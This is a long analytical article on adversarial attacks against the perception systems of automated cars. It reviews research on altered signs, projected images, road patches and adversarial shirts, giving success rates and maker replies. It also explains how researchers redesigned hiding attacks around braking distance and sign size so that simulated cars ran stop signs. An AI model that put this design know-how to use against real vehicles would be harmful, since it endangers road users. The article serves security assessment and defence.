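Shared suppliers could widen the problem. Dede and colleagues note that most car makers buy their electronic control units from other companies, and that developers widely reuse models trained by others. A flaw in one such model could appear in several brands. Dede and colleagues also recommend "homogeneous AI solutions" for the industry. Common components may be easier to check and maintain, but they would also let a successful adversarial pattern work on more cars.

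Even so, Dede and colleagues do not present an altered sign as a danger to a whole fleet. They worked through five hypothetical attacks on automated cars and rated each for its impact and its "cascade effect", or how far the damage could spread.

| Hypothetical attack | Impact | Cascade effect |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or markings | Medium to high | Low |
| Break-in to the car's internal network, with false data fed to its planner | High | High |
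| Corrupted training data about stop signs | High | Medium |
| Malicious update sent from the maker's servers | High to crucial | High |
| Jammed sensors and communications, or forged satellite navigation | High to crucial | High |

The altered sign has the lowest rating in both columns. Dede and colleagues reason that it affects only the cars that pass it and that workers could restore it within hours of someone noticing. An attacker who breaks in over the internet could automate the attack and reach cars in many countries. An attacker who uses stickers can reuse the design but still has to visit every sign.

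### No driver and no quick repair

In driver assistance, the driver may notice what the software misses. Dede and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a Tesla's lane detection failed on blurred markings and detected false lanes from stickers. They say a human driver would probably have noticed the alteration and used common sense. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues add that some makers are also removing other checks, citing Tesla's decision not to use lidar or radar and designs that turn camera input directly into steering commands.

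This argument is based on how the cars work, not on experimental results, and it probably overstates what a supervisor can do. The person supervising Autopilot in Florida, for example, did not prevent the crash. When ENISA announced the report, it called the human driver the most common cause of traffic accidents and expected autonomous vehicles to reduce deaths, but warned that they might pose "a completely different type of risk". Removing the driver may therefore make the roads safer overall while leaving cars more exposed to this kind of attack.

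Much of the urgency depends on the claim that vehicles and rules change slowly, but that claim has the weakest support. If a manufacturer could fix every car within days of the first attack, waiting would do little harm beyond what happened in those days.

Dede and colleagues say that fixing cars without over-the-air updates can take considerable time and effort. They are discussing a break-in over the internet, but the point would apply equally to a faulty vision model. Cars that can download updates are easier to fix, but only once a fix exists. Dede and colleagues consider existing defences partial, since training a model on adversarial examples, for instance, protects it against only a limited set of attacks. They also warn that security added late tends to be complex, expensive and hard to maintain. Finding a defence and designing it into the car may therefore take longer than delivering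 it.

Their account of regulation, however, suggests that rules can begin to change before a disaster. They write that publicly reported attacks on cars over the previous three years, some on AI and some on ordinary electronics, made policymakers and the industry aware of the problem fairly quickly. They then list regulations and initiatives that they present as following from this awareness, including a UN regulation that covers a car's cybersecurity from development to decommissioning. This is the closest the argument comes to an analogy with earlier car hacking. But several items on the list date from 2014 to 2017, before most of the attacks they mention. They also urge regulators to take account of the specific features of AI models, which implies that the general rules did not yet do so adequately.

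The remaining argument is precautionary. Stephen Quest, director-general of the Joint Research Centre, said European regulations should ensure that safety risks do not cancel out the benefits of autonomous driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, argued in a statement carried by ActuIA that security should be a precondition for putting these vehicles on European roads. Neither statement includes an estimate of how likely an attack is.

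The case for urgency therefore rests mainly on the claims that errors can kill, that driverless cars have nobody to correct those errors, and that a remedy would take a long time. The claims about access and general weakness are also needed, but they show only that an attack is possible. A pattern that worked on many cars would make the threat more serious, though the conclusion could hold without one.

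### Three meanings of "critical"

"Critical" can mean that an attack would be grave if it happened, that one is likely soon, or that preparing for one is urgent. Writers often switch between these claims, although the evidence for them differs greatly.

There is a good case that an attack could have grave consequences, at least if it hides a pedestrian or vehicle from the system. In their summary, Dede and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are complex to carry out, especially without people noticing, but argue that the "dire consequences" should lead car makers to build defences anyway.

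There is far less evidence that an attack is likely soon. Guesmi and colleagues write that adversarial attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios", but their example is an experiment in which a printed image still fools a classifier under different lighting and from different angles. Dede and colleagues call adversarial machine learning an "immediate threat" to autonomous vehicles in one chapter, but write in their summary that the evidence so far consists of theory and of experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. They rate their five hypothetical attacks for impact, ease of detection and recovery time, but not for likelihood. They expect attackers to have stronger incentives as cars come to depend more on AI, which is a plausible forecast, but only about motives.

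Preparation can be urgent even if an attack is unlikely in any given year. For illustration, if the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year and a defence takes ten years to reach most cars, the chance of at least one attack before then is nearly 10%. If the defence took only a month, the same yearly risk would give much less reason to hurry. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly a defence can reach most cars, but its supporters say too little about this.

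How much preparation the argument justifies also depends on how burdensome the measures are. Many of the measures Dede and colleagues recommend are fairly modest, such as response plans, simulated incidents and repeated security tests throughout a model's life. They also recommend mandatory standards for reporting AI security incidents. A small risk could justify measures like these more easily than keeping driverless cars off the road.

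Perhaps the best reason Dede and colleagues give for acting early is that the same technical problems underlie deliberate attacks and accidental failures, so a more robust system would be safer even if no attacker ever appeared. This applies most clearly to better testing, because specialised defences can make a system perform worse on ordinary pictures, as Gilmer and colleagues described.

### Who raises the alarm, and what they measure

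A sceptic can object that the people who warn about these attacks also publish them, and tend to measure success on models tested in isolation. If so, the argument may rest on results chosen to look alarming.

The point about motives is only partly fair. Guesmi and colleagues have published an attack that uses raindrop patterns to disrupt a vision system, and their survey calls for work on new attack strategies as well as defences. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, however, mainly work on defences, and ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are public bodies. People who build defences also benefit when others take the threat seriously, but an interest in the outcome doesn't make a result wrong. Some attack researchers have produced evidence that weakens the case for alarm. Wang, Luo and colleagues, who design such attacks themselves, showed in 2023 simulations that fooling a detector need not make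 a car run a stop sign.

The complaint about measurement is much stronger. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues classify 158 of the 237 papers they cover as general computer vision and only 79 as specific to autonomous systems. Of the 68 papers on attacks, 19 are specific to autonomous systems. Their summary of physical attacks gives success rates of up to 91.49% for stickers and up to 90% for flat patches. Where a study reported several results, they gave the maximum or a typical value, so the summary doesn't show how often the same attack failed.

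They also overstate their leading example when they say that stickers virtually imperceptible to people deceived numerous cutting-edge models used in autonomous vehicles. The stickers were plainly visible, and none of the models that Eykholt and colleagues fooled was the vision system of a car on sale.

The demonstration by Dede and colleagues has a similar limitation. They trained YOLOv5, a later version of YOLO, on photographs of German roads and attacked it in two ways. In the digital attack, they slightly altered the whole picture, and the detector reported more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. In the other, they imitated a sticker by changing a few pixels in an existing photograph, and the detector misclassified a "keep right" sign as "priority road". They did not print the sticker or film it from a car, and they illustrated each attack with a single street scene without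 giving a success rate.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues concede much of the point about isolated models. They write that researchers still run most tests on standard vision models and image collections, which contain no moving vehicle and no feedback from its actions. But they add, as sceptics tend not to, that such tests can also make a system look safer than it is. A model that resists attack on standard images may fail when it has to combine several sensors or deal with other road users.

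Their main answer is that newer research is closing the gap. Simulators such as CARLA-GeAR, SafeBench and RobustE2E let researchers study an attack's effect on the whole driving system, including how a wrong action changes what the camera captures next. This answer is reasonable but so far incomplete. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues themselves report that research groups use incompatible sensors, attacks and scenarios, and that small differences in simulator settings can markedly change the results.

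Dede and colleagues, writing about security awareness in companies, argue that people often take security seriously only after they suffer an incident or discover a vulnerability, partly because most people think bad things are less likely to happen to them. This is a good reason to publish attacks, since a published attack can give a warning that would otherwise come from an accident. But a high success rate against an isolated classifier is still weak evidence about cars, and better evidence has to come from tests on the cars themselves.

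## Do the attacks work on cars that are on sale?

Researchers rarely try these attacks on cars that people can buy. Wang and colleagues found only two earlier studies of hidden or fake signs that had done so, and each had used a single car model and tried every attack once. Their own study, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, covered four models from 2023 or 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The team borrowed or rented the cars and drove each past altered stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs, depending on which signs the car could read.

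The alterations came from three published hiding attacks: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (2018) and attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). All three had already shown some transfer to other models in physical tests, so they seemed to have the best chance against an unfamiliar car. None of the groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the original researchers' advice. On research models, two of the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals and one worked better. The team computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and knew nothing about the models inside the cars.

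The tests took place on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. Each car approached the sign three times per pattern, starting about 50 metres away and driving at 5 mph, the garage's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. With clean signs, the display was right every time.

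Car 1 could read only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limit signs, and Car 2 both. That made five pairings of car and sign and, with six patterns for each, 30 combinations. The table shows the number of runs in which each attack hid the sign, next to the transfer rate from the attack's original paper.

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Cars 3 and 4, speed limit |
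|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, both against Car 2's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The rates in those papers were also poor predictors of which attack would work. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest transfer rate and had previously fooled a commercial car of unknown model, but it failed against all four cars here. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest rate, yet the version computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from Car 2 in every run.

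### Why both sides can cite the result

Sceptics can point out that the attacks failed in 28 of 30 cases. Someone who copied a published attack and tried it on a randomly chosen popular car would most likely fail. Map data can't explain the failures, because the signs were temporary ones on a garage roof and weren't on any map.

Supporters of the critical-threat view can answer that an attacker doesn't have to choose a car at random. Only two of the cars could read stop signs, and one of those missed the sign every time under two different attacks. Other cars of the same model with the same software would presumably miss it too. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems may be much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than research models are. They guess that the maker tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the car runs an older recognition model because new ones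 take years to reach production.

The average is more relevant to the owner of a typical car, and the Car 2 result to manufacturers, since any of them might be selling a car like it. But the public can't tell which car failed. Under its agreement with the makers, the team named only five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and said it had tested four of them. It told all the makers about its results, but outsiders can't check whether the maker of Car 2 has fixed the problem.

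The study's headline figure also comes from a narrow set of tests. The team tried only hiding attacks on two types of sign, in good light, with patterns it had not adjusted to the cars. It ran each combination only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so a few of the 28 failures may have involved partly effective attacks, though surely not most of them. The team stopped at three runs because testing one car already took more than two hours, and the light would have changed during a longer session.

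The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

The original papers' 51.6% and the car tests' 6.67% are also not directly comparable, because the papers counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the car tests counted whole approaches. The difference matters most if the car stores what it detects, since detecting the sign in a few frames could then be enough for the attack to fail.

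### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The stop sign icon stayed on until the car had passed the spot, and a new speed limit appeared when the car reached it. An ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's type and position for at least a minute, which is called spatial memorization. Car 1 did not show this behavior.

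A car with this design needs to detect a sign only once. Suppose that the car has $m$ opportunities to detect the sign as it approaches, and that a hiding attack works at opportunity $j$ with probability $p_j$. If the outcomes are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability $p_1p_2\cdots p_m$. An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every opportunity. If it works at opportunity $j$ with probability $q_j$, it succeeds with probability $1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_m)$.

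The number of chances depends on the car's speed. If the car can detect a clean sign from distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, then $m=d/(vt)$. Researchers usually measure success in a few distance bands, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres. With $n$ equal bands, each contains $m/n$ chances, which gives the study's two metrics:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

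Here $f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}$ is the share of frames in band $i$ in which the hiding attack works, and $f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}$ is the same share for the appearing attack. SysHA and SysAA estimate success over the whole approach.

Suppose a car has 20 independent moments when it could store a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of working all 20 times. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment has a probability of $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of working at least once. To have an even chance of success, the hiding attack would need to work about 97% of the time at each moment, and the appearing attack only about 3%.

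In practice, successive moments are not independent, because a camera records nearly the same picture from one frame to the next. If a pattern either worked throughout an approach or failed throughout, the hiding attack in the illustration would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real approaches fall somewhere between independence and this all-or-nothing case, so the formulas probably exaggerate the difference but give its direction correctly.

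Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to the three hiding attacks. They printed stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. In the table, the known model is the detector used to compute the pattern, and the figures for unfamiliar models are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | Known model, frames | Known model, whole approach | Unfamiliar models, frames | Unfamiliar models, whole approach |
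|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Counting approaches instead of frames lowers the attacks' average success rate on unfamiliar models from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% on real cars. The counting method may therefore explain much of the gap between the original papers and the car tests.

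The sticker results show that a hiding attack can fail if it works poorly over one range of distances. Against the known model, the stickers hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign, and 2% if it needs half a second. The tests showed only that one second is enough, so the time the car actually needs could be anything up to that.

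This scoring can also make a hiding attack look less dangerous than it is. If a car first detects a stop sign at 8 metres, the attack counts as a failure because the icon appears before the car passes the sign, but at 30 mph that is too late to stop at the line. In the tests on the roof, a pattern that delayed detection until the last few metres would also have counted as a failure.

The low speed on the roof also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, and the car needs one second to store it. By the study's formula, the attack would then succeed about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The team drove slowly for safety, so some patterns that failed on the roof might work on a road. The low speed also makes the result for Car 2 more striking,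 because both attacks had to hide the sign for much longer than they would in traffic.

Spatial memorization can't fully explain the low rate. Car 1 didn't have it and still resisted all six patterns, while Car 2 had it and missed the sign under two of them. Differences between the cars' vision models probably matter at least as much, but nobody outside the companies can examine them.

There is stronger evidence that making a detector see a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one. Zhao and colleagues designed both kinds of attack. Over a car's whole approach, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. Counted by frames on the known model, however, the hiding attack worked about three times as often as the appearing attack.

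### Earlier tests and the makers' replies

An attacker who makes many patterns and discards the failures may do better than 6.67%. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues did this for Harman International's automotive security unit in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They computed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs using classifiers they had trained themselves, showed them on a television, and photographed the screen from different angles and distances. They then tested the photographs on a different classifier, which stood in for the car. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the viewpoints. The team picked a final set by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove one production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

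Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Sometimes the car read the wrong speed that the team had intended, and sometimes its sign recognition froze for about a minute, which the team also counted as a success. If the car showed nothing, the team counted a failure, because they considered ignoring a doctored sign a sensible response. In the 2025 tests, a blank display counted as a successful attack, so the two success rates are not comparable. The 40% also applies only to signs that had passed a severe selection, though a determined attacker could repeat that selection without access to the car's software.

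Other early demonstrations involved Tesla cars and cameras made by Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, and both companies replied publicly. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tried to make a Tesla Model S lose its lane or follow a false one. The lab had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so it could feed in altered pictures and read the lane detector's output while designing the attack, but the finished road markings needed no such access.

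The lab could hide a lane line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and it concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust. Creating a false lane took only a few small stickers on the road at a junction, which led the car into the oncoming lane while its automatic steering was on. The report gives no success rate, and Morgulis and colleagues remarked that the lab had not yet shown the attack in real driving conditions. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines. That training would make a real line hard to hide, but it might also make the system mistake a few marks for a line. So creating false objects was again easier than hiding real ones, though perhaps for a different reason.

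Tesla didn't dispute the result. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla called it "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. That argument wouldn't apply to a car without an attentive driver. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post. Tesla had already fixed the main software flaw that let the lab control the steering remotely, but Tesla didn't mention a fix in its reply about the stickers.

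Tesla had a better answer to another of the lab's experiments, in which an image on a television switched on the automatic wipers. The television stood directly in front of the windscreen, and Tesla said that drivers would not face this on the road. The lab suggested that a screen at the roadside or on the car in front might have the same effect, but did not report testing either.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack on older Teslas. The security company's researchers first designed stickers to fool their own webcam classifier, and the stickers also worked on the Mobileye camera in a 2016 Model S and Model X. The researchers then removed the stickers one at a time, until a single strip of black tape, with no computed pattern, was enough to make the car display a 35 mph limit as 85. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a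 Tesla into speeding* reported that the cruise control began to accelerate towards the false limit in a demonstration. Fortune (2020) reported that this happened only if the driver switched on the assistance function in a particular sequence around the altered sign.

Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too. This is partly fair, because the tape did make the 3 look more like an 8. But McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, and The Drive noted that the researchers had looked for changes that would still let a person easily read it as 35.

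The result applies to one generation of camera. According to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*, Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions handled such cases, and the tape reportedly failed on newer Teslas. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's hardware by then. But neither company told McAfee of any plan to fix cars already on the road, so those cars probably stayed vulnerable.

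Projected images leave nothing behind on the sign or the road. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) calls them phantoms and studies ones that appear for a fraction of a second. A related paper, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera*, describes using a projector, which a drone can carry, to attack a driver assistance device that anyone can buy. In *Signs from above*, a reporter who discussed the drone attack with Mobileye wrote that the camera had accepted a street sign that no human driver would. Mobileye insisted that this was neither an exploit nor a vulnerability, since the system had seen an image of a sign and recognised it. The reporter conceded that the device could do little harm because it doesn't drive the car, but Mobileye also said that this level of recognition would be good enough for semi-autonomous cars.

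Mobileye has a point, because a camera that recognises a picture of a sign is working correctly. But a car that acts on the result needs some way to tell a real sign from a picture of one. Spatial memorization makes this more important. Three of the four cars in the 2025 study stored a sign after seeing it for a second, so a projected sign might affect a car long after the projection ends. This is an inference, because the study used only real signs in that test.

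### Tests on cars since 2025

If storing signs makes cars easier to fool with fake ones, an appearing attack should work much better on commercial cars than the hiding attacks did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested one on cars from two unnamed leading brands. Two members of the team had also worked on the four-car study. The team used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or logos but are detected as traffic signs. They had no access to the cars' models and generated the pictures using public ones.

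One kind of picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "children crossing" sign. The team drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear any stored sign. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

This doesn't contradict the 6.67%, because the two studies tested opposite effects. It fits the prediction that fake signs are easier, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from spatial memorization. The team didn't test older attacks of this type on the same cars. In digital tests on eight research detectors, its new pictures fooled the detectors 82.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% and 17.0% for two older attacks, so the better design probably helped too.

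The pictures were also less discreet than the comparison with graffiti suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a picture showed a real sign, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life. The advantage of these pictures over a real sign depends on how many passers-by would ignore them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-car test of hiding attacks with a comparable range of vehicles, so the low rate still stands, but it rests on one study of 2023 and 2024 models. Much of the newer work does not test production cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tests research models on photographs of altered signs printed on A4 paper. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attempt to lead a self-driving car to a destination of the attacker's choosing, using patterns on a screen carried by another vehicle. Its physical test used a Donkey Car, a small model vehicle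 controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer.

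## Does a perception error become a crash or a traffic violation?

Most tests on commercial cars checked what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car would then have driven through the junction. Researchers study that question mostly in simulation, because tests with real cars are expensive and dangerous.

### Braking distance and tracking

A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a steady rate $a$ needs this distance to stop:

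$$d_{\min}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues assumed that a car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and that 3.4 m/s² is a safe rate. At the maximum rate, a car stops in about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. At the safe rate, it needs 18, 26 and 36 metres. A car that first detects a stop sign from closer than its stopping distance will cross the line even if it brakes at once. An attack that hides the sign therefore has to work while the car is still farther away than that.

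An attack must also get past the tracker, which starts a track once the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames and deletes it only after $R$ consecutive misses. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, $H$ is 4 and $R$ is 6. A tracker from one research paper uses $H = 4$ and $R = 40$. Suppose a pattern hides the sign in each frame independently with probability $p$. Then a given run of $R$ frames deletes an existing track with probability $p^R$, and a given run of $H$ frames starts a new one with probability $(1-p)^H$.

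If a pattern hides the sign in 90% of frames, it has a 53% chance of deleting the track when deletion takes six missed frames in a row, but only a 1.5% chance when it takes 40. With the same pattern, the chance that any given four frames in a row start a track is 1 in 10,000. Keeping a car from registering a sign is therefore much easier than making it drop one it has registered, and it is the only option against a car with spatial memorization. To prevent registration, the pattern has to work from far away, where the camera first picks up the sign.

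*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that even an attack that succeeds against the detector 98% of the time may not affect tracking.

### Five attacks that ran no stop signs

Wang and colleagues tested this with the same three hiding attacks that later failed on most of the four commercial cars. They paired the attacks with four detectors:

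| Attack | Detector | Component-level success |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 41.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% |

The team got these figures by printing full-size signs, putting them beside a real road and filming them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4. In earlier studies, the camera had usually moved straight towards the sign, unlike a car on a road. The team divided the approach into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames per band.

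They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. Each time the simulated car had the sign in view, the program kept or dropped the detection at random, according to the rate measured at that distance. The rest of the simulated system consisted of a tracker, Apollo's planner, and standard steering and speed controllers. The car approached the stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed from different starting positions. Wherever it stopped reliably for a clean sign, it also stopped for the altered one, and none of the five attacks caused a violation.

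Their worked example is the attack by Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3. At 30 mph the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the detector finds a clean sign in every frame and the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those five metres in less than 0.4 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames a second. The chance that the detector misses the sign in all seven is $0.096^7$, less than one in ten million. So the tracker still has a record of the sign when the car has to start braking.

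The highest score in the table, 71.2%, also overstates the attack's effect. It is a plain average over nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 could not find even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away. Each of those five distant bands still counted as a complete or nearly complete success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers made the sign harder to detect only within 10 metres, which is too close to matter at these speeds. For this pairing, much of the gap between a high score and zero violations therefore comes from how the score is calculated, and the tracker had little to correct.

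The zero violation rate is not entirely reliable either. The patterns for Faster R-CNN barely worked on the detector alone, perhaps because the team used a different version of the model, so that pairing is a weak test of the rest of the car. The result also depends on hard braking. At 35 mph, the attack by Jia and colleagues on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. At that gentler rate, the car has to start braking 36 metres away, and between 30 and 35 metres the pattern hid the sign in 96% of frames. However, YOLO v5 detected a sign without the pattern in only about half of the frames at that distance. Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for an unaltered sign with gentle braking, so the detector's limited range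 may account for some of these failures.

Dropping detections at random probably also favours the car, because real misses tend to come in clusters, and it takes a cluster of misses to delete a track.

### Designing the attack around the car

In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues changed how the attacks were computed. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for a range of sign sizes in the picture and given every size equal weight. A moving car does not see the sizes equally often. A sign of real width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in a camera with focal length $f$ at a size of

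$$s=\frac{fL}{D}.$$

At constant speed the car spends the same time on every metre of road, but the sign grows slowly in the picture when it is far away and quickly when it is near. Most frames therefore show a small sign. If the camera takes $\eta$ pictures a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

$$\left|\frac{dF}{ds}\right|=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2},$$

so a sign that is 50 pixels wide deserves four times the weight of one that is 100 pixels wide. The first change was to sample sizes in these proportions. The other was to ignore distances that do not affect the outcome. The team kept only the stretch between the last braking point and the farthest distance at which the detector can find a clean sign.

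Computing a pattern for a narrower range of apparent sign sizes helps because a pattern computed for all sizes tends to work badly at middle distances. In a separate simulated test, a pattern computed for all sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but in almost none between 10 and 20 metres. A pattern computed only for small sizes hid it in 68% to 81% of frames between 10 and 20 metres.

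With both changes, the attacks caused many violations. The table covers the combinations in which the car always stopped for a clean sign:

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
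| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With both changes, the average rate rose from zero to about 70%. The new size weighting alone averaged 20%, and the narrower range alone averaged 28%. The attack worked better at higher speeds, because the car had to make its decision from farther away, where the sign looks small and is easier to hide. At 25 mph, the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 failed every time until the team also smoothed the pattern, and even then it worked only once.

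These results also show that an attack's component-level score is a poor guide to whether the car will commit a violation. The original attack on YOLO v2 scored 71.2% against the detector but never made the car run the sign. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 scored 62.3%, yet it made the car run the sign in 18 of 20 trials at 30 and 35 mph.

The first half of the study supports the sceptical view with good evidence that published success rates exaggerate the danger. It is weaker evidence that the danger is small, since one research team overcame most of the difficulty by choosing its distances more carefully. The study also supports the critical-threat view by showing that hiding attacks can defeat a tracker and planner, though only under conditions that favour the attacker. In that demonstration, the team knew the inner workings of each detector, the car relied on a camera alone, and no real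 vehicle was used. The four-car tests used the published attacks without this redesign, so they do not show how well the redesigned patterns would transfer to commercial cars.

### Pedestrians

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also simulated an attack in which a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. Even without the redesign, the published attack caused collisions in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version caused them in 82%. With YOLO v5, the original attack caused no collisions at 25 mph, but at 35 mph the car hit the pedestrian in 6 of 10 runs.

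So the study's claim that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system holds for stop signs, which it examined most closely, but not for people. The pedestrian figures need some caution because the team added the patterns to real video digitally instead of printing the shirts, and reported no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. YOLO v2 had a 100% collision rate under the original attack at 30 and 35 mph, where it had also been unreliable with clean stop signs.

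The collision rate in these simulations does not show how fast the car was going when it hit the pedestrian. The detectors usually found the pedestrian again at close range, so the car may have braked before impact. A car at 30 mph that starts to brake hard 10 metres away still hits the pedestrian, but at about 17 mph.

### When errors accumulate

A car can register a stop sign once and act on it later, but it has to keep estimating the lane's position from new images because that position changes as the car moves. If a pattern on the road makes an estimate wrong, the car steers slightly to one side and takes its next image from the wrong place. Over successive frames, these errors add up and move the car further off course.

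Suppose that the faulty steering produces a constant sideways acceleration $a_y$. After time $t$ the car has moved sideways by

$$y=\tfrac{1}{2}a_y t^2.$$

A car accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² moves half a metre in one second and two metres in two seconds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, it has 0.9 metres on each side and would reach the line after about 1.3 seconds. An attack on steering can therefore succeed by causing consistent errors for a short time, whereas an attack on a stop sign must prevent detection over a long approach.

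Sato, Shen and colleagues used this weakness in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021) to attack automated lane centering, the driver assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. Their adversarial pattern looks like a dirty patch on the road. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, describe the attack's success rate as very high. In one of the simulations, a car drives normally along a local road for about five seconds, then veers left when the patch takes effect and hits an oncoming truck.

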